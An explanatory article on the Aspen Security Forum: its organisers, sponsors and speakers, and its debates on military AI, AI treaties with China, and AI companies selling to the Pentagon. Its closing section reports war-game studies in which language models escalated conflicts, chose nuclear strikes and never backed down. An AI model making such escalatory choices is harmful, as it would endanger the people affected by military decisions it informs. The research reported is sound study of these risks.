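# The Aspen Security Forum and its debates on military AI

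## Who runs the Forum, who pays for it and who speaks

The Aspen Security Forum is a public conference on national security and foreign policy, held over a few days each summer in Aspen, Colorado. Officials, foreign ministers, company executives and academics speak on stage, mostly answering questions from journalists. The Aspen Institute, a nonprofit based in Washington, runs the conference through its foreign policy programme, the Aspen Strategy Group. The Forum describes itself as the premier conference of its kind in the United States. Axios, in *Pentagon abruptly withdraws from Aspen Security Forum* (2025), placed it among the most high-profile and exclusive.

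AI takes up a small part of the programme. The Aspen Security Forum's *2026 Agenda* (2026) lists about thirty sessions over four days, and two, totalling 75 minutes, have AI in their titles. AI also comes up in sessions on China, cyber security and the defence industry.

### From counter-terrorism to foreign policy

The Forum began as a meeting about terrorism. Clark Kent Ervin, the first inspector general of the US Department of Homeland Security, joined the Aspen Institute in 2005 to found its Homeland Security Program, and according to Security Magazine he already had a security conference in mind. The first Forum ran from June 28 to 30, 2010. The Aspen Institute (2010) promised more than fifty officials, industry leaders and thinkers, including Admiral Mike Mullen, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The subjects were aviation, ports, borders, mass transit and intelligence, with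 some attention to "cyber-terror". Boeing, IBM, AGT International and the Ford Foundation sponsored the event. David Sanger of The New York Times was one of the moderators and was still moderating at the Forum in 2026.

The Strategy Group took over the Forum sometime between 2015 and 2020. Ervin was still presenting it in July 2015, when Aspen Public Radio interviewed him for *Aspen Security Forum brings debut appearances from Lynch, McCain* (2015). By April 2020 the Strategy Group was in charge, and it cancelled that summer's event because of COVID-19, according to the Aspen Institute's *Aspen Security Forum Cancels 2020 Summer Event* (2020). The Forum and the Strategy Group merged under Nicholas Burns, a career diplomat who ran the Strategy Group from 2009. The Aspen Institute's *Nicholas Burns Stepping Down as Executive Director of the Aspen Strategy Group* (2021) lists the merger among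 his achievements but gives no date.

Joseph Nye, a Harvard political scientist, and Brent Scowcroft, national security adviser to two Republican presidents, founded the Strategy Group. Its co-chairs are now Condoleezza Rice and Nicholas Burns. Rice was secretary of state under George W. Bush and directs the Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford University. Burns left the group in December 2021 to become ambassador to China and returned as co-chair in 2025, the year Nye died. Anja Manuel, a former State Department official, has been the group's executive director since Burns left. She also runs the Forum, with Niamh King as director under her.

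Manuel is also a principal of Rice, Hadley, Gates & Manuel, a consulting firm she co-founded. The firm is also named after Condoleezza Rice, former national security adviser Stephen Hadley, and former defense secretary Robert Gates. All four spoke at the 2025 Forum.

### On the stage and off it

Most sessions last between 30 and 50 minutes. A panel usually has three or four speakers and a moderator from a news organisation, while a "fireside chat" is a one-to-one interview. Four speakers sharing 45 minutes get about ten minutes each, so a panel remark later cited as a company's position may have been made with little time to explain it. The Forum livestreams every session in Aspen and afterwards posts videos and transcripts. Many of the transcripts are machine-generated, so strange words or figures need checking against the video.

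The Forum also runs events away from the main stage, which in 2026 included a film, bird-watching and a talk by the journalist Katrina Manson on her book about Project Maven, the Pentagon's effort to have AI pick out objects in drone footage and other imagery. A retired vice admiral who had directed the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency questioned her. Podcasters record episodes on site. The Rising Leaders Program, a Strategy Group scheme for young professionals, brings its members to the Forum and gives them separate meetings with speakers.

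The Aspen Security Forum's *Participant Logistics Memo* (2026) required people attending in person to apply for a pass, which cost $4,000, or $12,000 for a "patron", with hotel and flights extra. Townspeople could buy tickets for the opening evening and the film. The organisers counted over 700 people in person in 2025 and over 600 in 2026, according to the Forum's newsletter, *The Weekly Leaf* (2025, 2026). The Korea Daily's *Aspen Becomes Global Hub for Security Dialogue Amid North Korea's ICBM Threats* (2025) put the 2025 crowd at around 600, so the apparent fall may partly reflect differences in who was counting. The organisers also claim thousands of online viewers each year.

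Serving American officials used to be the main attraction. The secretary of state, the CIA director and the national security adviser spoke in 2023, and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff spoke in 2024. In 2025 the Pentagon withdrew its speakers the day before the opening, over what its spokesperson called "globalism". The 2026 agenda had the serving US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, and several senators, but no serving Pentagon official or US commander. It had a former navy secretary, a former head of Cyber Command and a former supreme commander in Europe instead. Foreign governments still sent serving officials, including Belgium's defence minister and Norway's chief of defence.

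The Forum also holds a shorter edition in Washington each December. *The Weekly Leaf: 2025 ASF DC Recap* (2025) reports that more than 250 people attended in 2025 and that Andy Baker, the deputy national security adviser, discussed the administration's new National Security Strategy off the record. The public recordings therefore leave out some of what officials tell Forum audiences. As of December 5, 2026, the next Washington edition was scheduled for December 9, according to the Aspen Security Forum's *Save the Dates*.

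The 2027 summer Forum will be held in Napa, California, from July 18 to 20, because Aspen's airport will close for six months of renovation. Aspen Public Radio's *Aspen Security Forum will not return to Aspen in 2027* (2026) reported that the Forum was the only major recurring event to leave town because of the closure. The organisers plan to return in 2028.

### Other Aspen events on AI

The Aspen Institute runs several programmes that deal with AI, and readers can easily credit the Forum with something that happened at another one. The Strategy Group also holds a closed summer workshop for its members and invited experts. It publishes policy papers from the workshop, whereas the Forum produces recordings of conversations. The 2026 papers are about Latin America and the rest of the Western Hemisphere.

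Aspen Digital, the Institute's technology programme, runs the Aspen Cyber Summit, a separate conference on technology and cyber security policy. Aspen Digital (2026) scheduled this year's summit for November 18 in Washington. The programme raises its own money, but its *Our Funders* page lists Google, Mastercard and the Hewlett Foundation, all of which have also supported the Forum.

The Congressional Program, which works with members of Congress, held a conference on AI for them in May 2025. Two months later its head, the former Republican congressman Charlie Dent, sat on a Forum panel about AI with executives from Anthropic and OpenAI, which makes the two events even easier to confuse.

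### Sponsors and speakers

Technology and defence companies make up a large part of the sponsor list, and most of them also have a speaker at the Forum. The table lists the sponsorship and speakers of ten companies. The 2023 column uses the Aspen Institute's *United States and global leaders to address urgent national security* (2023) and the 2024 column uses its *Leaders from the United States and around the world* (2024). Both are June announcements, and the organisers added speakers after each. The 2026 column uses the final acknowledgements and sessions on the Aspen Security Forum website (2026). A dash means that the company was not a listed sponsor and did not employ a listed speaker.

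| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Sponsor; Kent Walker | Sponsor; Kent Walker | Sponsor; no speaker |
| Microsoft | Sponsor; Brad Smith | Sponsor; Teresa Hutson | Sponsor; Lisa Monaco |
| Amazon | — | Sponsor; Liz Martin | Sponsor; Arrow Augerot |
| Intel (chips) | Sponsor; no speaker | Sponsor; Pat Gelsinger | Sponsor; Robin Colwell |
| Anduril (autonomous weapons) | Not a sponsor; Chris Brose | Sponsor; Chris Brose | Sponsor; Chris Brose |
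| Lockheed Martin Space | — | Sponsor; Robert Lightfoot | Not a sponsor; Robert Lightfoot |
| Boeing | — | Sponsor; Stephen Biegun | — |
| Vantor (satellite imagery) | — | — | Sponsor; Dan Smoot |
| Anthropic | — | — | Sponsor; Tarun Chhabra |
| OpenAI | — | Not a sponsor; Anna Makanju | — |

Smaller military and AI suppliers have paid too. Govini (which sells data software to the Pentagon), the AI company Pryon and Gecko Robotics all sponsored the 2024 Forum and had executives among the speakers. Of the 21 sponsors that year, 12 had a speaker on the June list. For 2025, the December newsletter has a heading thanking partners, but its text doesn't name them. Eight of the 2024 sponsors, including Google, Microsoft, Intel and Anduril, had speakers at the 2025 Forum. In 2026 the Forum had eight "Premier Partners", its top group of sponsors, and all but the Rockefeller Foundation had a speaker.

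News organisations, too, support the Forum and provide some of its speakers and moderators. The Forum thanked the Financial Times as a supporter in 2026, and two of the paper's journalists moderated four sessions. Dow Jones, which publishes The Wall Street Journal, was a Premier Partner. One of its analysts sat on the trade panel, and Journal reporters moderated two sessions.

The overlap between sponsors and speakers does not prove that a sponsor can buy a place on the agenda. Brose spoke for Anduril in 2023, when the company was not on the sponsor list, and Makanju spoke for OpenAI in 2024, when it was not listed either. Citi and MITRE, a nonprofit that runs research centres for the US government, supported the 2026 Forum but had no speakers on the agenda. The organisers of a conference on AI and defence would also want to hear from Microsoft and Anduril whether or not they paid. But the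 overlap can still shape a discussion. On the longer of the two AI sessions in 2026, two of the four panellists came from Premier Partners: Intel's head of government affairs and the president of the Hewlett Foundation. The other two were a Dutch minister and a partner at the venture capital firm a16z.

The Forum discloses only part of what sponsors get for their money. It publishes their names, but not what each one gave or on what terms. Its page for prospective partners advertises an audience of "influential leaders", shows photographs of private breakfasts from 2022, and gives a phone number but no price list. The Forum also hosts partners' own publications, including Microsoft's account of how its Security Copilot product automates the detection of cyber threats. Press coverage is another likely benefit. The articles that the organisers collected after the 2026 Forum include one from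 Defense One, quoting Brose, about Anduril's pitch for a robot "wingman" to fly with Army helicopters.

The Strategy Group lists its own donors separately. They currently include Bank of America, Chevron, McKinsey and MITRE, but no weapons maker or AI developer. An older list, the Aspen Institute's *Aspen Strategy Group Supporters*, included both Lockheed Martin and Microsoft.

The obvious objection is that a company that sells to the Pentagon can help pay for an event where its own executive tells people who influence Pentagon purchases what the Pentagon should buy. The Aspen Institute's *Statement of Standards* (2015, revised 2021) gives the Institute the final say over topics and speakers, and funders may not "dictate or veto content or participants". A sponsor can still suggest a speaker, as anyone can through a form on the Forum's website, and the rules do not require a moderator to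 mention on air that a panellist's employer is helping to pay for the event.

The Aspen Strategy Group's *Conflict of Interest Policy* covers a different problem, the private interests of staff. Employees must disclose a conflict and then stay out of any discussion or decision about the party concerned. Two of its examples fit Manuel's position closely. In one, the Forum might approach a staff member's consulting client for sponsorship, and in the other, a client wants to speak. The policy's weakness is that disclosures go to a three-person senior management team that includes the executive director. The policy does not require anyone to publish disclosures or recusals, so outsiders cannot tell how often either happens. Its definition of staff does not mention the co-chairs, one of whom is Rice, and it has no rule on sponsors whose executives speak.

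### Terms the speakers use

"The Pentagon" is the US Department of Defense, which some 2026 documents, including the Forum's agenda, call the Department of War. A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its time. An AI agent is a system that carries out tasks using tools such as a web browser or code editor, whereas a simple chatbot only answers questions.

Adoption, to the Forum's audience, means that soldiers, analysts and officials use AI, not just that a laboratory has invented it. Diffusion is the spread of one country's AI systems and chips to users in other countries. A 2026 session on diffusion featured an executive of G42, an AI company from Abu Dhabi. Export controls are government limits on selling or supplying a technology abroad, here advanced chips and AI models.

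Deterrence means preventing an act by making the actor expect to lose more than it would gain. Catastrophic risk is the possibility that AI causes harm on the scale of mass death or a war between great powers.

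## Eric Schmidt's 2022 call for an AI treaty with China, and the debate around it

### AI at the Forum before 2022

AI first appeared at the Forum as one of several new technologies. In July 2018, a single panel covered artificial intelligence, drones, robots, quantum computing and data analytics, according to the session description published by Aspen Public Radio. The speakers were Teresa Carlson, who ran Amazon's cloud business for governments; Stacey Dixon of IARPA, which funds research for US intelligence agencies; Will Hurd, a Republican on the House intelligence committee; and Samuel Visner of MITRE.

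Amazon employees had just written to Jeff Bezos to protest the company's sale of facial recognition software to police. Carlson told the Forum that Amazon was "unwaveringly committed" to the US government. The Intercept (2018) described her remarks as the company's longest public discussion of its military and police work in months, and found that only a technology trade journal had mentioned them.

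At the following year's panel, on China, Chris Brose of Anduril and Tony Thomas, a retired general who had led US Special Operations Command, discussed the contest for military technology with David Sanger. Copies of the video are undated, but Oakes (2019) posted the session on the Forum's website on July 20, 2019, and the Aspen Security Forum's (2024) list of past speakers also puts it in that year. The 49-minute session's topics included AI in the Pentagon, 5G networks, unmanned systems and China's aims, according to the outline on Class Central, a course directory. At the same Forum, Robert Ashley, the director of the Defense Intelligence Agency, described a project to replace the military's main intelligence database with one that uses AI and computer vision, according to *Tenth annual Aspen Security Forum*, by the agency's own Van Dam (2019).

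Other sessions in those years covered related subjects. Brose returned for an interview in 2020, and a Forum newsletter made his book on AI and autonomous weapons its book of the week. A panel that year included the chief executive of Shield AI, which makes self-piloting drones. The Aspen Security Forum's *2021 D.C Edition* (2021), which contains the November 2021 agenda, lists no session with AI in its title. The closest is "Preserving America's Technological Edge", with speakers from the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, Raytheon and the software start-up Rebellion Defense. Nearly all of these speakers bought military technology, sold it or had commanded the people who use it, and the usual question was whether the United States was moving fast enough.

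### What Schmidt said

Eric Schmidt was chief executive of Google from 2001 to 2011. He then chaired the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress created to advise on AI and defence. In July 2022 the Forum still listed him as chair of the commission, which had closed the previous October. In an essay published that spring, before the Forum met, Schmidt (2022) argued that faster fighting and delegated decisions could make conventional wars harder to control, and that AI might upset the basic premises of nuclear deterrence.

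The panel took place on July 22. The Aspen Security Forum's *A New Frontier* (2022) lists Schmidt, Microsoft president Brad Smith and Senate intelligence committee chair Mark Warner as speakers, with Anja Manuel as moderator. It includes no transcript, so press reports are the main written record of what Schmidt said.

Asked about morality in technology, Schmidt said he had been naive about the power of information in Google's early days, and then turned to China. He began his argument with the Cold War, when he said the nuclear powers arrived at a "no surprise" rule about nuclear tests in the 1950s and 1960s and later banned the tests. Countries still notify each other before missile tests, and the others use the launches to train their own missile defences. *AI Could Become Bigger Threat Than Nuclear Weapons, Warns Ex-Google CEO* (Hale, 2022) has the fullest set of quotations.

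Without such a rule, Schmidt said, each side assumes the worst about the other. Americans see China as "corrupt or Communist or whatever", the Chinese see America as failing, and somebody concludes, "Oh my god, they're up to something". He warned that "because you're arming or getting ready, you then trigger the other side". Scholars of international relations call this a security dilemma, which can arise without an aggressor when two governments cannot tell defensive preparations from offensive ones.

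Schmidt's proposed remedy was "some kind of treaty around AI surprises", but he said negotiating one would require technologists who understand where AI is heading, and Chinese counterparts who do too. He asked who in the US government would do the work, and said the Chinese side was worse. According to Fox News, he asked, "Who do we call?" and said he had looked for the right person in China without success. He concluded, "We're not ready for the negotiations we need."

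Schmidt proposed only that the United States and China warn each other, and he introduced even that tentatively, with "Let's say". In the published quotations, he did not ask for a limit on AI weapons or a halt to research, define an AI surprise, or suggest what should happen to a country that caused one.

Schmidt also simplified the history. The Soviet Union broke a testing moratorium in 1961. The 1963 treaty banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but left underground testing legal. Washington and Moscow did not agree to give each other 24 hours' notice of every long-range missile launch until 1988. The rule that Schmidt wanted to copy therefore took decades longer to establish than his account suggests, even though each government knew whom to contact in the other.

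### What the headlines added

Hale's headline called AI a potentially "bigger threat" than nuclear weapons, and Adam Smith's article in The Independent (2022) was titled *Google's former head says AI is as dangerous as nuclear weapons*. Schmidt makes neither claim in the words the two articles quote. He did say, just after the nuclear comparison, that nobody was working on the problem "and yet AI is that powerful", which gives some support to the headline of Vice's *Eric Schmidt Thinks AI Is as Powerful as Nukes*. But Vice also described him as calling for a regime like mutually assured destruction, in which each side holds back because the other could destroy it in return. AI Business' *Eric Schmidt calls for superpowers to adopt a Cold War approach* put "deterrence treaty" in quotation marks, but Schmidt's words in the speech it quoted were "treaty around AI surprises".

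The difference matters because a notification rule works by reassurance rather than by threat, as deterrence does. In its tweet that day, which Mezha.Media reproduced, the Forum chose a more faithful quotation, the line about not being ready to negotiate.

The coverage mostly left out the other two speakers, who had addressed the objection that the other side would cheat on any such treaty. Warner said that America had helped create its problems in cyberspace by walking away from talks on international rules in the 1990s. He had some sympathy for officials who feared that only the well-behaved would comply, but he wanted at least a debate on special cases, such as whether the victim of an attack that brings down a health care system should need less proof of who did it before striking back. Brad Smith replied that "there's never been a rule that wasn't violated by somebody", which is why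 countries have police and courts. His reply is weak because no police force has authority over the United States and China.

### How far the nuclear comparison holds

Vice objected that governments agreed to control nuclear weapons only after Hiroshima, Nagasaki and years of tests had shown what the weapons did. It argued that AI had shown nothing comparable, and that the real problem with AI was that it reproduced the biases of the people who built it. Vice also said that AI could not drive through a major city, but a year later California allowed Waymo to sell driverless rides across San Francisco. The objection also overlooks how Schmidt thought an arms race could start. Two rivals can frighten each other into one over a technology that has not yet destroyed anything, if both expect it to be decisive. But Vice's point about timing is a good one, and a panel at the 2023 Forum unintentionally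 supported it.

That panel, on July 21, 2023, discussed whether treaties could still limit weapons. The Aspen Security Forum's *New Technologies and Old Treaties* (2023) has the transcript. The speakers were Mark Esper, defense secretary under Donald Trump and by then a partner in a venture capital firm that invests in military AI; Bonnie Jenkins, the State Department's under secretary for arms control; and Manuel. Manuel defended talking to Beijing about AI by recalling that the United States had proposed UN control of nuclear technology in 1946, when it was ahead, and that the first real arms control treaty came in 1963. She meant that early proposals can pay off even when they seem hopeless, though in her example the treaty came 17 years later, after the Cuban missile crisis.

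The comparison is weakest on verification. A nuclear explosion shakes the ground and a missile launch shows up on satellites and radar, so a country that breaks its promise to give notice will probably be caught. An AI model is trained inside a data centre that may be doing ordinary commercial work, and the result is a file that anyone who holds it can copy. Esper said that a government considering any treaty must ask whether it can check compliance well enough to have confidence in it. Jenkins said of AI that "we're not there yet", and gave this as a reason why traditional treaties could do only so much. Her department was funding research on using AI to verify agreements.

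Jenkins also described the state of New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals. Russia had suspended its participation but promised to respect the limits. It had stopped sending some of the required notifications, and the United States had responded in kind. This could count against Schmidt's proposal, since notification was the part he wanted to borrow. But Moscow also said it would keep giving notice of missile launches under the separate 1988 agreement, which suggests that a small rule that serves both sides can outlast a large treaty, at least when each side can see whether the other is complying.

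AI's civilian uses create another difficulty. Countries have almost no peaceful reason to set off a nuclear explosion, but companies train AI models every day for search, translation and medicine. Esper called AI "an enabling technology for everything else". Negotiators would have to define which training runs or tests governments must disclose to each other, and a definition broad enough to include the dangerous ones would also expose many business secrets.

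Private companies own most of the technology, so Sanger wondered whether formal agreements between governments made sense. Manuel thought they did, as part of an "all of the above" approach that included controls on advanced chips. She said governments could perhaps regulate the largest models, but not every algorithm, and not open-source models, which anyone may download. To show what small actors could do, she cited an experiment in which an AI system came up with 40,000 toxic substances, including the nerve agent VX, within hours. She said the researchers were in Switzerland, but they worked for a small company in North Carolina and had prepared the experiment for a Swiss conference. They made none of the substances. The example still supports her point, because a no-surprise treaty between two governments would not have covered that company.

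The panel had more to say about what could come before a treaty. Jenkins wanted norms and guidelines, which a country can begin by itself. The United States had announced that it would stop destructive tests of anti-satellite missiles, and 155 countries then backed a UN resolution to the same effect. In February 2023 she had announced a declaration on the responsible military use of AI, which included a commitment to involve humans in any decision to use nuclear weapons. Britain and France had already made the same commitment. A government can announce its own restraint even if it has no one to call in Beijing, which was Schmidt's complaint. But China need not follow, and Manuel understood that it had not fully signed up.

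Manuel thought the nuclear limit was the best place to start because everyone could agree on it. She said John Allen, a retired general, had been holding quiet, unofficial talks with Chinese counterparts for a couple of years, and that they had agreed to it too. Those counterparts apparently had no authority to sign an agreement.

Even this limit was open to interpretation. Sanger had heard Pentagon officials speak of a human "on the loop", who supervises a system and can step in, rather than "in the loop", who must approve each action. Esper accepted a human on the loop for a ship's automatic gun that fires at incoming missiles, but insisted on a human in the loop for nuclear weapons. He also wanted AI to sift warning data so that leaders could decide faster. Sanger pointed out that if an adversary did the same, everyone would have less time to decide. A human with two minutes to approve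 a machine's recommendation has little control over the decision, despite being in the loop.

Esper ended by saying that whoever got there first would dominate warfare for some time, that America had to move "faster and faster", and that treaties would not keep up. He also wanted ethical guardrails, but a Chinese official who heard his closing remarks could reasonably have reached the conclusion Schmidt feared.

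### The White House and Google in 2023

Two days earlier, eight months after ChatGPT's release, the same Forum had held a broader discussion of AI risk, recorded in *The Promise and Peril of Artificial Intelligence* (Aspen Security Forum, 2023). Arati Prabhakar, President Biden's science adviser, sorted the risks into four groups: damage to truth and trust in democracy; threats to safety and security, from self-driving cars to cyber attacks and biological weapons; harm to privacy and civil rights, including bias; and lost jobs. She did not mention an arms race set off by mutual suspicion, though it would fit under security. Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, spoke of opportunity, responsibility and security, and put more weight on the benefits.

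The moderator, Ryan Heath of Axios, asked about powerful models that companies release for anyone to use. Prabhakar replied that every model, open or not, should be safe and effective before release, but conceded that "we actually don't have tools and methods today" to know whether a model meets that standard. When asked if that meant the models were unsafe, she said "Don't know" and called it "a bad place to be".

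It was a striking remark for the president's science adviser to make beside an executive whose company was selling such models. To get around this problem, Walker proposed judging AI by its use. He argued that regulators have long experience with medicine, finance and transport and can set tests for each, whereas a single standard for a general-purpose system is very hard to write. This approach is sensible for a medical product, but it helps much less with the open models Heath had asked about, because their makers do not know what users will do with them. Walker also argued that countries should compete to write the best AI rules rather than the first, and that it would be worth taking six months or a year to write them.

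Manuel told the Friday audience that Prabhakar had left Aspen early to get an agreement with the companies "out the door". On July 21 the White House announced that seven of them, including Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, had voluntarily committed to measures such as testing their systems before release, with outside experts taking part, and sharing information about risks. Esper found the commitments broadly consistent with the five ethical principles for AI that he had issued at the Pentagon in 2020. Sanger doubted that the commitments could reach people outside the big companies. They also didn't resolve the problem Prabhakar had raised, since a company can promise to test a model without anyone knowing which results would prove it safe.

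Heath mentioned that the Chinese ambassador, Xie Feng, who was also at the Forum, had called AI a possible area for cooperation that day.

### What followed

In a later conversation at the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological dangers, Schmidt again proposed starting with a "no-surprise" treaty and explained it better than he had in Aspen. He said a country should not test in secret, because a rival could detect the test and react to it. He also wanted humans to keep the final decision over nuclear and autonomous weapons, and complained that "we do not have a theory of deterrence going forward", as Jaworek reported.

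In 2025 Schmidt co-wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* with Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. The paper describes a deterrence scheme called "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", in which a state that tries to gain sole control of the most powerful AI must expect its rivals to sabotage the project, first by cyber attack and if necessary by bombing data centres. The name deliberately echoes mutually assured destruction, and the scheme is roughly what Vice had wrongly read into Schmidt's 2022 remarks.

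The no-surprise rule and the threat of sabotage are in tension. Both depend on governments knowing what their rivals are building, which Jenkins had said they could not yet verify. Advance notice calms rivals under a no-surprise rule, but rivals who threaten sabotage can also learn from it what to attack and when.

Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2023 to hold talks on AI, and delegations met in Geneva in May 2024. Tarun Chhabra, then at the National Security Council, was one of the American team's two leaders; he later spoke at the 2026 Forum representing Anthropic. In November 2024 Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Manuel had recommended that limit as a starting point 16 months earlier. Their statement included no way for either side to verify this and did not require notice of AI tests.

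## AI companies on military use and competition with China, 2024 to 2026

In July 2024 the Forum's conversation with AI companies was still mostly about elections. Anna Makanju, OpenAI's vice president for global affairs, and Teresa Hutson of Microsoft joined Condoleezza Rice on July 19 to discuss how AI might affect democracy (transcript in Aspen Security Forum, *Democratic Resilience in the Age of AI*, 2024). Makanju said OpenAI had shut down several covert influence operations, and that its own tools had cut some investigations from days to minutes. She also said that OpenAI did not let people generate images of real individuals. The company was holding back its voice and video software until it had "absolute confidence in the safety mitigations", and it released both within five months.

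The moderator, Alex Ward of Politico, then brought up China. Eric Schmidt, who had proposed a treaty with Beijing two years before, had apparently told that week's audience that the American lead was growing. Rice asked people to imagine Nazi Germany or the Soviet Union getting the atomic bomb first. She argued that if something goes wrong with AI in a democracy, reporters, whistleblowers and congressional hearings will expose it, which will not happen in Beijing. She concluded that America should "run fast, run hard" and that the government should not slow it down with regulation. Her faith in hearings conflicts with her opposition to regulation, since exposing a problem is of little use if Congress then hesitates to act. Rice also said that China could not do generative AI without the chips it had been denied, though it would catch up eventually. Six months later DeepSeek, a Chinese company,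 released a model that came close to OpenAI's best.

Makanju added that China produces more AI researchers than any other country and that half of them work in the United States, so visas matter too. She supported the government's AI Safety Institute because people could not yet define or measure catastrophic risk. Rice worried that no university, or group of universities, had the computing power to match Microsoft, and she did not want commercial incentives alone to steer the technology.

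### The Anthropic and OpenAI panel of July 2025

A year later, representatives of the companies came to discuss selling AI to the government. On July 17, 2025, Kaitlan Collins of CNN questioned Tarun Chhabra, Anthropic's head of national security; Katrina Mulligan of OpenAI for Government, OpenAI's public-sector business; and former congressman Charlie Dent. The Aspen Security Forum's *Cracking the Code* (2025) has the transcript.

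Chhabra divided the contest with China into three races: who has the most advanced models, whose AI the rest of the world uses, and who puts AI to work fastest. He thought America could win the first two and still lose the third. Building the best models first, he said, would not prevent "some sort of strategic surprise" if soldiers and analysts did not use them. He said use spread fastest in the armed forces when a combatant commander started using a model and then told everyone else to. But he expected large gains only when units redesigned how they carried out a mission, and he thought the military had hardly begun to consider what AI agents would do in war.

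Later, when an audience member asked about foreign-born researchers and student visas, Chhabra said the competition was about "chips, talent, and energy" and that the country should be "maxing out" all three. He did not comment on the visa changes, but Dent did, saying that European universities were already courting top American academics.

Chhabra said China had added about 400 gigawatts of generating capacity in the previous year and the United States about 56. Official statistics roughly support him. China's National Energy Administration reported about 429 gigawatts for 2024. The US Energy Information Administration counted 48.6, but it leaves out rooftop solar, which the Chinese figure includes, so 56 is plausible. Capacity is the most a plant can produce, and both countries' figures overstate typical output. More than four fifths of China's addition was wind and solar, which run well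 below their maximum most of the time, and much of the American addition was solar panels and batteries. Chhabra also said how much power American AI would need by 2028, but the number is missing from the machine-made transcript. Anthropic's *Build AI in America*, published that month, put it at 50 gigawatts or more, about as much as the whole country added in 2024.

Chhabra saw bipartisan support for more power plants, for financing data centres abroad and for export controls. He was too hopeful about export controls. The administration had blocked sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China in April, but it reversed that decision in the same week as the panel.

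### Where Mulligan wanted to start

Collins asked what happens when AI reaches the battlefield, perhaps with the same model on both sides. Mulligan answered, "We don't know yet," and advised the military not to start there. She wanted more testing before anyone relied on these models in war. She said the Pentagon could begin with office work and its health system, for example by applying lessons from private medicine to traumatic brain injury. She was certain AI could help the Pentagon pass a financial audit. Intelligence analysts could use it to pull together scattered information and identify the hard questions that needed a person.

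Mulligan said that removing humans from critical decisions and enabling mass surveillance were "things that we aren't in the business of doing right now". She added that she did not know what the future held and that OpenAI would have to test its policy limits again as models improved.

She also wanted the government to look "under the hood" of new models before their release. This already happened occasionally, because people like her and Chhabra told their companies to talk to officials, but nothing required it. She argued that AI was the first technology of such consequence that the private sector had developed alone, and that the government had played a role in developing electricity, GPS and the internet. Electricity is a poor example, since Edison was a private inventor with private backers. American agencies also paid for decades of AI research. Her point is stronger if limited to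 the largest recent models, which companies built with their own money.

Mulligan said that when people asked her about the biggest risk from AI, she always answered "keeping on doing things the same way that we've always been doing them". She recalled that when she joined OpenAI about a year and a half earlier, the company was in a "defensive crouch" and talked about risk almost all the time. She thought the balance was now better. Delay can do harm, and a hospital system that misses a useful tool may lose patients because of it. But Mulligan did not apply her rule to the battlefield, where she advised keeping the old methods until the new ones had passed more tests.

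Both executives praised the Pentagon's new contracts. Its Chief Digital and AI Office had announced deals worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google and xAI days before the panel, following one with OpenAI in June. The Pentagon normally writes its requirements in private and then asks industry to meet them. Mulligan said that this time officials had admitted they did not know what they needed, and that "we have a better insight into what it should be doing than they do". Chhabra agreed that there was no other way. He also praised a new Army detachment that brings in technologists as lieutenant colonels to help work out requirements. One of its first four officers was OpenAI's chief product officer. The approach makes sense because few officials have used the technology, but it also lets a supplier help decide what its customer needs.

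Dent spoke mostly about Congress. He said lawmakers knew they had to regulate AI but had no idea where to begin or which agency should do it. He also said they would eventually have to override state laws. The country had set up a commission after September 11, and he suggested setting up one on AI "before there's a disaster".

The audience pressed the companies harder than Dent did. Shashank Joshi, The Economist's defence editor, asked whether agents would collect intelligence and carry out operations as well as analyse it. Chhabra could imagine teams of agents working in cyberspace, and said the companies' safeguards staff could see adversaries experimenting with their products. Two months later Anthropic detected a large Chinese cyber attack, which Chhabra called "a harbinger, not an anomaly" in Senate testimony quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic official to testify on how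 US can lead on AI*. Another questioner asked who chooses the values in a model. Mulligan said the companies do, without real oversight, and pointed to the document where OpenAI publishes its choices.

Evan Anderson of the Strategic News Service, a subscription newsletter, preferred the "more staid technologists" at the Forum, including Anduril and Pryon. He wrote in *SITREP* that the panel "mostly read as a complaint that people don't trust their products". Mulligan did make that complaint, citing an Edelman survey in which trust in AI was in the 30s per cent in America and Britain and in the 70s in China. She feared that Americans would win the technology race and then be too scared to use the result. Anderson's summary does not mention the contracts, the call for early government access or the advice against starting on the battlefield. A year later David van Weel, the Dutch justice minister,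 repeated the complaint at the Forum, saying AI had become "one of the most hated technologies" before people had really tried it.

### War games and nuclear escalation

Emma Belcher, president of the anti-nuclear-weapons foundation Ploughshares, welcomed Mulligan's caution about the battlefield, then cited recent studies in which war games that relied on AI escalated to nuclear use disproportionately often. She suspected bias in the data or the algorithms and asked for a comment.

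Mulligan did not know the studies. She said OpenAI had hosted a war game in Aspen before the Forum opened, and "it didn't lead to that outcome". She then changed the subject to OpenAI's work with the national laboratories. The company had put a copy of its model on a classified government supercomputer, where she hoped it would help scientists certify, without test explosions, that the nuclear stockpile still works.

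Belcher did not name the studies either, but the best known at the time was *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), by Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues. They tested five language models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. In each game, eight copies of one model governed eight invented nations for 14 turns, choosing from actions that ranged from negotiation to nuclear attack. All five models escalated at times, in ways that were hard to predict, and some built up arms even in a scenario that began peacefully. Nuclear strikes were rare and came mostly from a version of GPT-4 without the usual safety training, so "disproportionately" was a little strong for that study. *Human vs. Machine* (2024), by Max Lamparth and colleagues, compared models with 214 national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The two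 groups broadly agreed but differed significantly on some individual actions.

A later experiment supports Belcher much better. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London set three newer models against each other as leaders of rival nuclear powers: OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each pair played six games and each model played one against itself, for a total of 21 games and more than 300 turns. Tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for battlefield use, appeared in 95% of the games, but all-out nuclear attacks on the other country were rare. No model chose to give way or withdraw, even when losing.

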